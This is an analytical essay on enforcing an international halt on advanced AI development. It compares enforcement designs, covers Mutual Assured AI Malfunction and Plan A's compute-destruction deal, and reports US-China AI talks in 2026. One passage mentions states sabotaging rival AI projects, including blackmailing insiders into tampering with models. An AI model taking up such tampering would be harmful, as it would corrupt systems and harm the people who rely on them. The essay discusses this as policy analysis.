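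In August 1977 Soviet satellites photographed what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari desert. The Soviet government told the United States, and Western governments pressured South Africa into abandoning the site. The joint pressure stopped a test, but South Africa continued its program and went on to build nuclear bombs.

The superpowers sometimes put their rivalry ahead of nonproliferation. In the 1980s the United States gave Pakistan large amounts of aid despite its nuclear program, because it needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghans fighting the Soviet army.

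The NPT also let the superpowers keep their own weapons, so enforcing it protected their advantage. A halt like the one MIRI proposes would require the United States and China to give up the same technology they denied to others. A jointly owned authorized project would restore some of the incentive to enforce, because its members would have something valuable that outsiders lacked.

### Four ways to organize enforcement

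| Design | Who acts against a violator | Where it is most likely to break |
|---|---|---|
| One hegemon | The dominant state | Nobody can stop the hegemon from cheating |
| US-China pair | Both governments together | One protects a friend or cheats |
| Defensive coalition | Any member, with help from others | Members leave costly action to each other |
| Mutual threats | Each rival against the other | A rival's progress goes unseen or is misread |

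The United States could try to enforce a ban alone through its influence over Nvidia and other suppliers, but its chip controls are a discouraging precedent. Prospect's *Jensen Huang* blames their failure on loopholes and Trump's wavering. Gilpin's theory also predicts that the leader's advantage will shrink. One critic of Plan A puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and notes that China is ahead in electricity generation, batteries and industrial robots.

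One alternative to a single dominant state is joint enforcement by the United States and China. American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and about another tenth is in China, so the two governments could directly inspect roughly four-fifths of the total. With only two enforcers, each would know whom to blame if enforcement failed. They already share an interest in restricting others. After the two leaders met in Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a joint protocol to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026).

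Other countries would not simply obey. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman points out that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have their own interests and leverage. They could demand exemptions, security guarantees or a share of the profits in return for their help.

MIRI presents its draft as a defensive alliance against a common danger, like those former enemies have formed in wartime. Britain and the Soviet Union had distrusted each other for decades, but they became allies within days of the German invasion in 1941. Their alliance broke up soon after Germany's defeat. A coalition against superintelligence might have to last much longer, and its own members could create the danger.

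A larger group could include all the main chip suppliers, but each member would be tempted to leave enforcement to the others. Suppose a country loses 5 units by joining an embargo, and its joining makes each of the 20 members safer by 2 units. The group gains 40 units of safety, but the country that joins gains only 2 in return for the 5 it loses. A dominant state or a pair of states has less of this problem because it receives a larger share of the benefit.

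### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The fourth design has no common enforcer. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state aggressively pursues dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Besides the escalating attacks described earlier, the rivals could blackmail insiders into tampering with the model, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Former Google CEO suggests building data centers in remote locations*. Terrorists and small states could not take part in such a balance, so Hendrycks and colleagues propose separately keeping chips and dangerous models away from them.

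MAIM works only if rivals notice a dangerous project in time, whereas nuclear deterrence works even against a surprise attack because the victim can still retaliate. Jason Ross Arnold argued in a 2025 article for AI Frontiers that rivals could not reliably notice such projects in time. They can see chips and data centers, but a breakthrough in algorithms may change neither, and a fast project may finish before rivals understand what they have seen. A state cannot deter a project it misses, and it may attack a rival over a threat that does not exist. More spying might reduce these errors, but the target could mistake it for preparation for an attack.

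Hendrycks and colleagues expect spies and hackers to learn a great deal, partly because AI companies have weak security. If these companies tightened security to prevent theft, rivals would learn less and the deterrent would weaken. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds better prospects for observation with the other side's consent. It concludes that states could verify compliance with rules on AI work in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort, using monitoring hardware and a jointly checked data center. But rivals willing to install that equipment in each other's buildings would already have the kind of agreement that MAIM is supposed to work without.

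In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of MIRI argued that a bid for dominance is too vague a trigger and may become obvious too late. He argued that governments need clearer red lines, set far enough from the danger that they could confirm a violation and still have time to act. The compute limits in the later MIRI draft would serve this purpose, and inspectors can check them more easily than they can check a rival's intentions.

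Covert sabotage also conflicts with efforts to manage accidents. A state that practiced it would have to lie when a rival asked about a strange failure, so the rival could not trust that state's denials after a real accident.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A would deliberately expose each side's chips to the other under mutually assured compute destruction, described earlier. *Introducing Plan A* calls the deal "trustless", meaning that it should benefit each side even if the other tries as hard as it can to cheat. Mutual audits would answer much of Arnold's objection at declared sites.

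In an exchange with the AI Futures Project, the critic quoted above objects that the plan has no procedure short of destruction for settling disputes. When the two presidents in the scenario disagree over continual learning, they bargain and threaten until they agree. Most treaties try to replace such confrontations with agreed rules, but the critic doubts that rules could be found here, since any tiebreaker that suited one side would tend to be unacceptable to the other. One of the plan's creators replied that they had considered adding more structure and would welcome a better proposal, but that even case-by-case bargaining with open research would improve on the present.

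The critic also notes that the United States and China might not suffer equally. If losing all AI chips cut American output by 20% and Chinese output by 10%, China could gain relative power by triggering the destruction, or extract concessions by threatening to. China might also fear that an unstable American president would trigger the destruction for reasons unrelated to AI.

Friedman adds that Canada and Mongolia, the proposed hosts, would have their own interests, and that vulnerability does not necessarily lead to stability. Mongolia, which would host the American chips, depends heavily on trade with China, so China might have influence over the host as well as control of the permission messages that keep the chips running.

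How much risk is acceptable depends on what would happen otherwise. Davidson, writing for Forethought, argues that a faster intelligence explosion after the deal collapsed would make little difference to someone who already thought extinction was 99% likely. It would matter far more to someone who put the risk at 10% and expected a shortage of compute to prevent any explosion.

### Who inspects the enforcer

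The NPT does not require the five nuclear powers it recognizes to accept inspections. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civilian plants, but not military sites, to the IAEA, because West Germany and other allies complained that inspections would burden only their industries. An AI regime could not exempt military sites, because an enforcing state's army or intelligence agency would be among the most likely to run a covert project.

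Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors would check each other. That works while the two countries distrust each other, but smaller members would have no protection if they agreed to cheat. Inspectors from other members could guard against this by attending a sample of visits and publishing dissenting opinions.

A single authorized project would need similar checks from the inside. Its members could each place staff there and require several governments to approve every large training run. But every extra insider could also steal the model. If 100 foreign staff each had an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%.

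### What compliance earns

States that give up nuclear weapons under the NPT receive access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will negotiate disarmament. The MIRI draft denies AI chips to all non-members, so a country that stayed outside but built nothing dangerous would be treated much like one suspected of cheating. But if the regime gave such countries everything members received, no country would have a reason to accept inspections.

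Taiwan is the hardest case because the regime would need its chip factories, but China claims Taiwan as a province and would probably not let it sign a treaty as a state. Under a separate arrangement, the regime could offer Taiwan and other outsiders monitored chips and use of the authorized models in return for limited inspections.

Promises of protection would be less convincing. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory in return for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. A complying state would have less to lose from a broken promise if it received benefits every year, such as computing time or medicines.

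### When a great power defects

None of the four designs offers a reliable response if the United States or China openly breaks the ban. Either country could retaliate against sanctions or a strike, and under mutually assured compute destruction, the country that kept to the ban would have to expect to lose its own chips too.

Great powers sometimes leave treaties that no longer suit them. In December 2001 the United States gave six months' notice that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, as the treaty allowed. With the same notice period, a state with 100,000 H100s could perform about 6e26 FLOP before its exit took effect, more than it took to train Grok 4. To prevent this, a departing state would have to switch off its chips or leave them under inspection during the notice period, but nobody could force a great power to do so.

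The most believable threat is that a rival would resume its own development. This threat deters a government only if that government doubts it would win the renewed race. If the rival needed three months to detect the violation, one to decide how to respond and two to restart, the violator would gain a six-month head start. The rival could shorten this delay by keeping teams and data centers ready, but these preparations might look like a covert project.

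A commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario reads the deal in Plan A as one that will eventually collapse. On that reading, the deal succeeds if alignment research moves ahead of AI capabilities before then.

### Where US-China contacts stand

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but their talks do not yet cover enforcement. At their first official meeting on AI, in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side sent diplomats who wanted the United States to lift its chip controls, according to a Carnegie Endowment analysis. The analysis opposes easing those controls in exchange for Chinese safety commitments.

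The US and China resumed contacts after the May 2026 summit. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that officials held a first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade talks. Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents but kept chip controls off the agenda, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month and agreed to set up a channel for incidents and continue the dialogue. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House announcement gave no starting date for the channel. The announcement also did not specify which incidents would count or what information each side would share. According to *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy analyst Paul Triolo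 told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents.

The Chinese government does not present China and the United States as the center of world regulation. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported that a spokesman, when asked whether the bilateral dialogue would be enough, said the UN should remain the main channel.

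The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) summarizes their public positions that day. Bessent later said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions, but VOA found no such pledge in the written statements. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement. Before the meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

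The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next round of the US-China AI dialogue would be on November 27 (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*). Military contacts have also grown, with November meetings on crisis communication and avoiding dangerous encounters. The Korea Times reported on December 3 that Trump and Xi would meet again within days (*US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026).

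Researchers have gone further than the governments. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on November 24, Shih, Song and ten colleagues (2026), including scholars from both countries, examine how the two countries could turn broad goals for AI into specific claims that each could check. They group the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and recommend research on tools that both sides could trust. Such tools would address a practical obstacle to any joint regime, since neither government is likely to rely on monitoring equipment that the other designed alone. The researchers caution that some methods are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take further testing and the involvement of officials and companies.
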